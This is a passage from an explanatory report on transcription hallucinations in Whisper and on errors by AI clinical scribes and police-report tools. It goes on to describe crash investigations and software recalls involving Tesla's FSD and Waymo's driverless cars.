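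Part of the drop may come from how they measured it. They ran large-v2 through OpenAI's online service but large-v3 through the software platform Hugging Face, and they looked for invented text by checking for differences between two runs. If large-v3 gave more repeatable output in that setup, the method would have flagged less of its invented text.

Newer versions of Whisper still often invent text when nobody speaks. Zolkepli tested several versions on 42 clips of quiet room noise. Large-v2 wrote words for 85.7% of the clips, large-v3 for 61.9% and large-v3-turbo for 59.5%. If stray punctuation also counts as an error, all three failed on every clip.

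### Detecting invented text

Word error rate (WER) cannot measure hallucinations in silent recordings, because it divides the number of errors by the number of words spoken, which is zero. In long recordings, a short hallucination has little effect on WER. If a transcript of a 1,000-word consultation contains the invented phrase "and she has stopped taking insulin", its WER rises by only 0.6 percentage points.

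Loops can have the opposite effect. A Malay version of Whisper had a WER of 60.7% on Zolkepli's recordings of Malaysian speech, but 33.9% without the roughly 1% of clips that contained loops. Most of the model's transcripts were much better than the higher average suggests.

Test data can also hide the problem if it has been cut to the parts with speech, because most of the failures occur in the parts that are removed. Zolkepli searched audio collections for clips in which large-v3 produced loops or wrote words where a speech detector found no voice. The rate was 54.7% in AudioSet, which consists of YouTube clips, but only 0.41% in GigaSpeech, which consists of speech cut from sources including podcasts and YouTube.

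Sridhar and Wu flagged a clip if the WER between two runs was above 0.6, if the two transcripts' similarity in meaning was below 0.6, or if Whisper had inserted more than four words. They measured similarity with BERT, a language model that represents words of similar meaning as similar lists of numbers. The similarity score separates a change of wording from a change of subject. They then checked every flagged clip by hand.

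Comparing runs reveals invented text only if that text differs between them. If Whisper invents "thank you" both times, the transcripts match. Comparing meaning may also miss small but dangerous changes, such as a different dose in an otherwise identical sentence.

Forced alignment checks a suspicious phrase against the recording. The software assumes the phrase was spoken and finds the best position in the audio for each of its speech sounds. If the sounds fit poorly, or fit only when some are unnaturally short or long, the phrase is probably invented. Barański and colleagues suggest this as an extra check on phrases that a filter has already flagged, because it requires more computation and access to the audio.

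### Filtering the audio and the text

Voice activity detection (VAD) keeps non-speech audio away from the recogniser. A separate program estimates whether each short stretch contains a voice and removes the stretches that score too low. Barański and colleagues compared two such programs with other remedies, using speech with non-speech sounds added before or after it:

| Remedy | Transcripts with detected hallucinations | WER |
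|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Skipping silences longer than 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC VAD | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero VAD | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Removing loops and listed phrases from the text | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero VAD plus text removal | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The two zeros mean little because the researchers detected hallucinations by looking for loops and phrases on their list, the same things the text filter removes. The WER figures are better evidence, and they show that Silero worked far better than WebRTC.

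VAD works less well when noise resembles speech. Wang and colleagues report that a version of Silero correctly classified only 61% of clips in ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, so many of the rest would have reached the recogniser. A stricter setting would remove more noise but also more faint speech. In the aphasia study, the "non-vocal" stretches included very weak speech, so a filter that cut them would delete words and leave no sign of a gap. The speech in the comparison of remedies had been easy for Whisper to transcribe, so the results are weak evidence of how much of a soft-spoken patient's speech would be lost.

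Barański and colleagues left common expressions off the phrase list to avoid deleting ordinary speech. These include "thank you", the most frequent hallucination. Adding "thank you" would catch more hallucinations but also delete the phrase where speakers actually said it.

As a built-in safeguard, Whisper by default discards a segment if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. Aparin and colleagues found that hallucinated text often had a high average probability and a low no-speech probability, so this rule didn't discard it.

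Another safeguard detects loops by compressing the transcript like a computer file, since repetitive text shrinks more than normal text. If the transcript shrinks by a factor of more than 2.4, or if the average log-probability falls below −1, Whisper transcribes the segment again with more randomness in its choice of tokens. In the tests by Radford and colleagues, adding this step did not change the WER on any of the seven sets of long recordings. Transcribing a segment again takes extra time, and genuine repetition can trigger it. If OpenAI's online service used the same step, the added randomness could explain why invented text changed between runs in the aphasia study.

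These safeguards are not part of the model. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for running models, does not offer Whisper's thresholds, so a company that uses it has to add its own.

### Changing the model

Wang and colleagues retrained heads 1, 6 and 11 in every decoder layer on 105 hours of non-speech audio, with an empty transcript as the correct answer. The resulting model, Calm-Whisper, produced output for 15.5% of the city-noise clips, down from 99.97%. Its WER on clear audiobook recordings rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. When the team retrained the whole decoder in the same way, hallucinations almost disappeared, but the model became almost unable to transcribe speech, with a WER of 100%.

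The team had chosen the three heads using the same city-noise clips, so the reduction could be smaller on other sounds. Audiobooks also contain little faint or hesitant speech, which such a model might wrongly suppress.

Other researchers change the internal states while the model runs and leave its weights alone. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, compared noise clips that produced text with noise clips that correctly produced none. They identified the main directions, B, in which the decoder's states differed between the two groups, and removed that part of each state h:

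h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

The factor α sets how much to remove, and α = 1 removes all of it. The change raises Whisper's no-speech probability, so its own filter rejects more noise. To protect real speech, the method applies the change only if the original no-speech probability is at or above a threshold, which is 0.05 for large-v3.

Aparin and colleagues changed the encoder's states instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a state into many features, and adjusted the ten that best predicted hallucinations. All three methods have results for large-v3 on the same collection of city noise:

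| Method | Noise clips with output | WER on audiobooks | Other measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining three heads (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 15.5% | 2.12% → 2.19% | – |
| Changing decoder states (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 76.1% → 2.7% | 3.96% → 5.32% | 1.85% of speech clips rejected |
| Changing encoder states at two layers (Aparin and colleagues) | 96.0% → 19.9% | 2.11% → 3.70% | Chinese character error rate: 9.3% → 59.9% |

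The starting rates differ mainly because the teams applied different filters before counting, so the table does not give an exact ranking. The share of real audiobook speech that the decoder method rejected was measured on data that its developers also used to tune it. Across other test sets and model sizes, the method rejected between 0.41% and 9.97% of real speech. Results for Chinese probably got worse partly because the autoencoder was not trained on Chinese speech.

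Zolkepli argues that training on non-speech audio alone teaches a model to output less text, rather than to detect speech. A Malay version of large-v3-turbo, trained partly on such audio, produced text for 9.3% of noise clips, compared with 80.7% for the original. But it produced no text for 58% of clips with repeated speech, and it correctly transcribed 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% for the original. Those phrases came from 83 languages, so the model's specialisation in Malay may explain some of that loss.

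Zolkepli collected phrases that Whisper often invents, had speech software read them aloud and added 22,845 of these clips to the training data. The data then included examples of silence, where the model should leave out "thank you for watching", and examples where a voice says the phrase and the model should write it down. Zolkepli trained a pair of models in each of 33 configurations, one with the spoken phrases and one without. Adding the phrases reduced invented words on recordings without speech in 31 pairs and improved the transcription of spoken phrases in 32.

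The version that Zolkepli rates best wrote words for 47.8% of the recordings without speech, down from 99.9%. It recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. English WER rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and the average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. Zolkepli had chosen most of the recordings because large-v3 failed on them, so the 99.9% is not a normal failure rate. The experiment also does not show whether the specific phrases mattered. Adding them reduced the share of training clips with empty transcripts from 77% to 47%, and adding the same amount of ordinary speech might have helped as well.

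### Agreement between recognisers

A second recogniser can serve as a check if it makes different mistakes. None of the six other systems repeated the text that Whisper invented on the 187 segments from the aphasia study, so comparing transcripts would have exposed it. Even related models can make different mistakes. Zolkepli selected clips on which large-v3 looped, and large-v3-turbo looped on only 17.2% of them.

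Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that words were spoken when both tend to produce the same stock phrases. On recordings without speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs and 72.1% of large-v3-turbo's exactly matched phrases on Zolkepli's list. Two versions of Whisper could therefore both write "thank you" for the same recording without speech.

Running two recognisers also requires more computation and produces false alarms, because their transcripts differ over ordinary misheard words. If the software keeps only the words that appear in both transcripts, it will delete a drug name that only one recogniser recognised.

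Independent recognisers may be hard to find, since developers have trained several newer ones on Whisper's transcripts. Zolkepli argues that these models inherit Whisper's tendency to invent text, even when developers remove hallucinated transcripts from the training data, because the remaining data contains no examples of the error being corrected. Zolkepli did not test this on those models, and there is some evidence against it. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which Distil-Whisper, one such model, hallucinated less than Whisper on long recordings. Audio-language models, which can answer questions about a recording as well as transcribe it, also generate text from sound and may fail in the same way, but their error rates cannot be inferred from Whisper's.

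## Transcription errors in clinics, police work and courts

In October 2024, an Associated Press investigation found that hospitals were using software built on Whisper, although OpenAI advised against using the model in "high-risk domains". Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool from Nabla, a company that had adapted Whisper to medical language. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits.

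The investigation gave no error rate for Nabla's tool, only rates from other users of Whisper. A researcher studying public meetings found invented text in 8 of every 10 transcripts he inspected, and a developer found it in nearly all of his 26,000. Koenecke and colleagues measured a much lower rate of 1.2%, but their transcripts were only about one sentence long. If each sentence had an independent 1.2% chance of containing invented text, a transcript of 133 sentences would have about an 80% chance of containing some. Nabla said it knew about the problem and was working to reduce it.

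### What reviewers found in AI-drafted notes

Nabla's tool is an AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Typically, a speech recogniser transcribes the recording and a language model turns the transcript into a structured note, which the doctor should check before signing.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied real consultations at the University of California, Davis. In two months of 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. They checked 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit, and rated the severity of each error from 0 to 5:

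| Type of error | Drafts with the error | Drafts where it rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted information | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Invented information | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Information from the visit that was inaccurate or attributed to the wrong person | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. The physicians reported no errors in 68% of the drafts, but they were checking notes of their own consultations largely from memory, so the count excludes any errors they missed.

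Recorded or acted consultations let researchers give several products the same conversation. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collected 565 notes from three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and 5,898 of these passed a filter for importance. Two AI models then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 618 findings, or roughly 265 distinct errors, since some errors came up more than once. At least one confirmed error appeared in 31.3% of the notes.

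In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another note halved the prescribed dose of paracetamol. The test itself partly caused some errors, because it gave the scribes no patient records and they often invented a name or sex. Not counting invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

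The rate also depends heavily on what reviewers count as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI model more lenient instructions, it confirmed 79.0% of a sample of possible errors instead of 9.3%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. In blind checks, one clinician upheld 20 of 21 confirmed findings and another upheld all 12 they saw. But both clinicians also judged all the rejected findings in their samples, 13 in total, to be genuine errors. The strict count therefore probably leaves out real errors, although clinicians may tend to accept any error they are shown.

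Published error rates are hard to compare. Biro and colleagues (2025) found 127 errors in 44 draft notes from two products, almost three per note. The Hospitalist reports that a 2025 study of five platforms found an average of 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm. The physicians in Davis reported far fewer serious errors, but they used a different product and scale and were checking their own patients' notes.

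Doctors' own notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI-drafted notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. RT Magazine describes a US Veterans Health Administration comparison in which notes from 11 AI scribes were consistently worse than those from 18 clinicians.

AI scribes have won official approval despite known errors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the province's approval of 20 vendors. The province had given each vendor the same two simulated recordings. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, nine invented information, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. With only two recordings, a single difficult drug name could account for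 all 12 drug errors. Accuracy made up 4% of the total score, with no minimum, so a vendor could have won approval with a zero for accuracy. The vendors also produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight, so they could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result.

### Misheard words and badly written notes

An error in an AI scribe's note can come from the speech recogniser or from the language model that writes the note. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* gives examples of both from a Dutch-speaking clinic. The scribe wrote the drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg" (plant care) and nebivolol as a phrase meaning that the patient reports no fun. The words sound similar, so the recogniser was probably at fault. In another case, a patient described their history of cancer, and the draft note included advice to continue chemotherapy. The language model had probably turned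 part of the patient's history into advice.

Fox and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the writing stage causes errors of its own. They gave one product, Scribe A, finished transcripts instead of audio, so it had no speech to transcribe. Yet 21.3% of its notes contained a confirmed error, and some left out a diagnosis that the doctor had stated. The two products that received audio had errors in 40.4% and 42.3% of their notes, but the products also differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of mishearing. Both described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, which misheard words are unlikely to explain.

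A better transcript does not always lead to a better clinical note. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the transcripts and notes of six AI scribes separately. Two scribes had good transcripts and excellent notes, while another had an excellent transcript and a good note. When a language model summarises a transcript, it can leave out harmless recognition errors, but it can also omit or distort words that the recogniser got right.

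Recognition errors can still make summaries of conversations worse. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025) tested conversations in African-accented English and used a language model to score the summaries. Summaries based on machine transcripts scored on average 2 to 5 points lower than those based on human transcripts. A common measure of similarity in meaning showed no significant difference, so a developer who relied on it could have missed the drop in quality.

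### Differences between speakers

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that it came from how the systems handled pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar. These figures are too old to describe current products, but the more recent tests of aphasia, stuttering and accented speech still show differences between speakers.

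In clinics, transcription systems often make more errors on patients' speech than on doctors' speech. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) found this pattern in all three of its collections of medical conversations. An error rate averaged over both speakers can therefore hide a higher rate for the person describing the symptoms. TechTarget reports a comparison in which AI scribes performed less consistently than clinicians when there was background noise, or when speakers wore face masks or were not native English speakers.

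These results do not show how much the differences affect patients' care. To find out, researchers would need to compare the final notes for each group, because the language model may correct some misheard words and turn others into plausible false statements. Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not require them to submit test results.

### Police reports and other official records

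Draft One, from the body-camera company Axon, uses a version of ChatGPT to write police reports from a camera's audio. The EFF (2025), a digital-rights organisation that campaigns against such uses, explains that the software does not process the video. It leaves bracketed gaps for officers to add what they saw, but officers can delete them instead. The EFF also quotes a deputy police chief in Anchorage, who said the software cannot pick up anything that officers see but do not say aloud.

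According to Axon's account in Police Magazine, the software keeps strictly to the audio transcript, and officers must sign off on the report's accuracy. Keeping to the transcript may reduce how much the language model invents, but it does not correct recognition errors. If a suspect says "I didn't hit him" and the recogniser outputs "I did hit him", a report that follows the transcript will contain a false confession. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, warns that unclear audio could compound the language model's own errors, and leaves open how many errors will reach police reports.

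To count the errors the software made and how many of them the officer corrected, a researcher would need the recording, the software's first draft and the report the officer signed. But EFF concluded that neither a police chief nor an independent researcher has any meaningful way to audit how officers use Draft One.

Error rates from clinics are a poor guide to court hearings, asylum interviews, emergency calls or air traffic control, because both the speech and the safeguards are different. Pilots, for example, read instructions back to the controller, who then has a chance to notice a misheard altitude. In an asylum case, an official may compare transcripts of two interviews and treat a discrepancy as a sign that the applicant is lying, so a single wrong date could damage the case. Tests for these settings therefore need to count errors in names, dates, addresses and numbers separately.

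### How many errors people catch

The main safeguard in both clinics and police work is the person who signs the text. *From authoring to editing* points out that this safeguard works only if reviewers can find the errors and actually do the review, and argues that the published evidence on AI scribes does not measure either condition.

There is better evidence for dictated notes, an older kind. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognised notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures match a 2018 study of dictated notes, in which professional transcriptionists corrected the notes before doctors signed them. The result therefore does not show what a busy doctor would catch alone. Dictated notes are also easier to check, because the doctor has already chosen what they should contain.

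The risk depends heavily on the missing catch rate. Suppose 5.3% of drafts contain a potentially serious error, as in Davis. If doctors catch 90% of these errors, about one signed note in 190 will still contain one. If they catch half, about one in 38 will.

Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors in Davis signed nearly 15% of notes without edits, and treats this as a warning sign. It also cites the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, which warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The concern is reasonable, but the 15% figure is weak evidence for it. The doctors reported no errors in 68% of the drafts they rated, so even a careful reader would have left many notes unchanged. A heavily edited note doesn't prove careful checking either, because the doctor may have changed only the style.

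Omissions are probably harder to catch than false statements, because a reader can question a wrong dose but can notice a missing symptom only by remembering it. They are also harder for AI checkers to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the study by Fox and colleagues, found that language models were close to chance at detecting omissions in clinical notes.

Vendors sell AI scribes as a way to save time, which puts pressure on doctors to review notes less carefully. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial with 238 physicians, Nabla reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual care, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot had no significant effect. The trial did not measure whether faster doctors missed more errors. Researchers could test this directly by inserting known errors into draft notes, giving doctors different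 amounts of time to review them and counting the errors that remain.

### When the recording is gone

Nabla told Burke and Schellmann that it erased the original audio for "data safety reasons". Patients may welcome this, because recordings of consultations are highly sensitive. A California lawmaker told the reporters that she had refused to let a health network give technology companies audio of her child's appointment.

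Without the recording, however, a doctor who doubts a sentence in the note has only memory and perhaps the transcript to check it against. The transcript can show that the language model changed a dose, but not that the recogniser transcribed it wrongly. Patients also lose the best evidence for correcting their records, and researchers can no longer measure errors in real consultations or check whether a newer recogniser would have avoided them. Keeping the audio until the doctor has signed the note would help the doctor check doubtful sentences. Later audits would require keeping a sample of recordings for longer, with patients' consent.

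### Harm that nobody traces to a transcript

According to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, Ontario officials said they had received no reports of patient harm linked to AI scribes, which roughly 5,000 physicians in the province use. In the randomised trial, physicians used the two scribes in about 15,000 visits and reported one mild adverse event, though they said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". These reports are some evidence against frequent, obvious harm. But the trial lasted only two months, and a wrong entry in a patient's record may not affect treatment until much later.

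Doctors also report few of the errors they find. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied feedback from a hospital system in San Francisco, where 470 physicians had used a scribe in 50,123 consultations. Only 467 consultations (0.93%) had written comments. These came from 55 physicians, one of whom wrote 151. Of the 390 comments related to safety, 72 concerned medication errors, including wrong names and doses. The comments show that such errors occur in real use, but not how often, because many doctors may correct a note without reporting the problem.

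Harm from transcription errors is harder to count than vehicle crashes. A crash usually leaves visible damage, and US regulators require companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. Transcription has no comparable reporting system. If a note omits a patient's blood thinner and another doctor later prescribes a drug that causes bleeding, the hospital may record a prescribing error. To find the real cause, someone would have to suspect the note, learn that software had drafted it and compare it with what the patient said.

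## What crash investigations and recalls show about driving systems

Crash investigations and recalls concern failures on public roads. They cover far fewer events than a simulator can produce, but they can show whether a perception error changed what a real car did, and sometimes whether the repair worked.

According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, investigates possible defects afterwards. NHTSA does not approve driving systems in advance.

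### How failures become public

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or driver assistance was on at the time or shortly before. The public versions of these reports are brief. *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy hosted by the third-party site Platform Aeronaut, describes a Waymo colliding with a passenger car while changing lanes on an Arizona freeway. It lists the weather, the software generation and whether the Waymo was within its operational design domain (ODD), and includes a warning that involvement in a crash does not establish fault. In another report on the same site, about a crash in Austin, placeholders replace the exact date and location.

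If reports or news stories suggest a defect, NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation and demand data from the company. It can then upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, which is more detailed. A company that recalls its vehicles must file a report on the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. For driving software, the remedy is usually an update, and NHTSA can open a "recall query" if it doubts that the update worked.

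The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, investigates selected crashes in depth, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot order a recall. States have their own powers. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), for example, issues permits for driverless cars and can restrict where they operate.

### The Uber and Cruise crashes

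In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At about 43 mph, the car was then more than 100 metres from her, several times the distance it needed to brake to a stop.

Uber's software repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not recognise in time that she was crossing in front of the car. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings. When the software recognised the danger, it delayed its response for a second, as designed, to avoid braking for false alarms. The safety driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable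 cause and criticised Uber's safety management.

In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is often a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

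According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a human operator in California. It later paid a federal penalty of $1.5 million because its first crash reports said the car had hit a pedestrian but omitted that it had then dragged her, making her injuries worse.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns corruptions such as sun glare and airborne dust. FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to catch its errors. Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla also introduced degradation detection, software meant to recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough and to warn the driver.

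NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2.4 million vehicles in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By the time the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

The alleged defect is in how FSD detects degraded camera visibility. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, in which FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

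A late warning does little to help a driver at high speed. A driver at 60 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 100 metres to stop, which the car would cover in 3.7 seconds without braking. If the alert comes one second before impact, the car will hit the obstacle before the driver starts to brake. The driver may also have noticed the fog or glare without knowing that FSD could no longer handle it.

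Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024, seven months later, and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. In its own analysis, Tesla found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. "Affected" could mean that the driver would have been warned earlier, not that the crash would have been prevented. The result also suggests that the update would probably not have helped in the other six.

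Tesla had told investors in April 2025 that a technique it calls "direct photon counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. On 2 July 2026, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked for the technical details and test results. It also asked:

- how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- how much time passes between an obscured view, the system's recognition of it, the alert and the system switching off
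- whether each car in a crash had the updates, and how long before impact it gave its last alert
- how many miles Tesla vehicles had driven each month in each driving mode since July 2024

The times would help show whether FSD detected the problem too late or detected it but delayed the warning. The agency also requested material on an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. The title suggests that some people at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it does not show what they had tested or whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

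At the time of that request, NHTSA's engineering analysis of the alleged defect was still open, and the agency had made no final finding. The nine crashes may be an undercount. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes.

### Closed freeway lanes before and after a recall

Waymo began driverless service on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). By Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one of its cars in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures.

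On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade said his car sped up in a construction zone in May despite signs, lights and police in the distance.

Waymo gave two possible reasons for the May incidents, and both may have contributed. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, a car could detect every cone correctly and still drive between them to avoid a slow lorry. Waymo's lists of detected objects should help show which error a car made, but the recall report does not give the number of cars that made each error.

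The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and the new software addressed both explanations. It recognised construction zones better, gave them priority over other freeway hazards and slowed the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help. The company started updating the cars on 16 June, began returning them to freeways on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. Press coverage of the return came later, including *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) on 29 July.

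The cars drove into closed lanes again in the autumn. The new recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Three days before the last three incidents, Waymo had changed where its cars could drive in order to reduce this risk, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*.

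The DMV described two of the November events in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone. The zone was on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). On 6 November, another car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles during a "traffic break" in San Francisco. In a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

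On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The DMV said the new incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and the fixes made after May, CBS News reports. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has an effective fix.

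Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets and filed a second recall on 19 November, which covered 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a final remedy and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. Waymo said none of the closed-lane incidents had caused a collision or injury.

The June software did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. Waymo's first recall report described 13 incursions, and the second described 11. Comparing the rates would require the number of freeway miles the cars drove in each period, and ideally the number of construction zones they encountered. Engadget notes that Waymo expanded its California service area in August, so exposure may have risen.

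Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in comments to The Verge that Waymo had been struggling with small details, such as a gap between two cones, since it adopted end-to-end learning, according to Clubic. A system that learns from examples may misinterpret a familiar object in an unusual setting, which would be a case of distribution shift. This is an outside expert's hypothesis, and Waymo's description of the May incidents neither confirms nor excludes it.

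These incidents often involved several cars on one day because a fleet runs the same software. Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, came after two of its cars hit the same truck within minutes, according to The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024). Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists a recall over wrong predictions of a towed vehicle's movement, which was the error in that case. A shared software error can affect every car that meets the same situation, whereas one human driver's misjudgement does not make the next driver more likely to repeat it.

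### Floods, school buses and police directions

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The car had detected the hazard, so the failure was mainly in its response. A perception limit may also have contributed, because a sensor that detects the water's surface may be unable to measure its depth.

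As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day, using weather restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA (2026) told the company that it still had to describe the final remedy. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. This suggests that the first restrictions were not enough.

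The school-bus recall of December 2025 is a clearer failure to respond. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for the bus but then drove on too early. The software had wrongly determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it out of the way.

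Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. It installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall.

This explanation probably does not cover every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports six cases in Atlanta since May 2025, and any that happened before the August release must have had another cause. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 cases. In one, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

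The update also fixed only part of the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices and reports it.

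On the same day as its second freeway recall, Waymo filed another over intersections where police direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes the 8 May crash that led to it. A car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* gives the same basic account and adds that Waymo completed the software update on 6 November.

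The car had recognized the officer's hand signal but stopped following it after losing sight of the officer, so better gesture recognition would not have prevented the crash. The car needed to store the instruction, much as some commercial cars in the sign-recognition tests stored a sign that had disappeared from view.

### The Santa Monica collision

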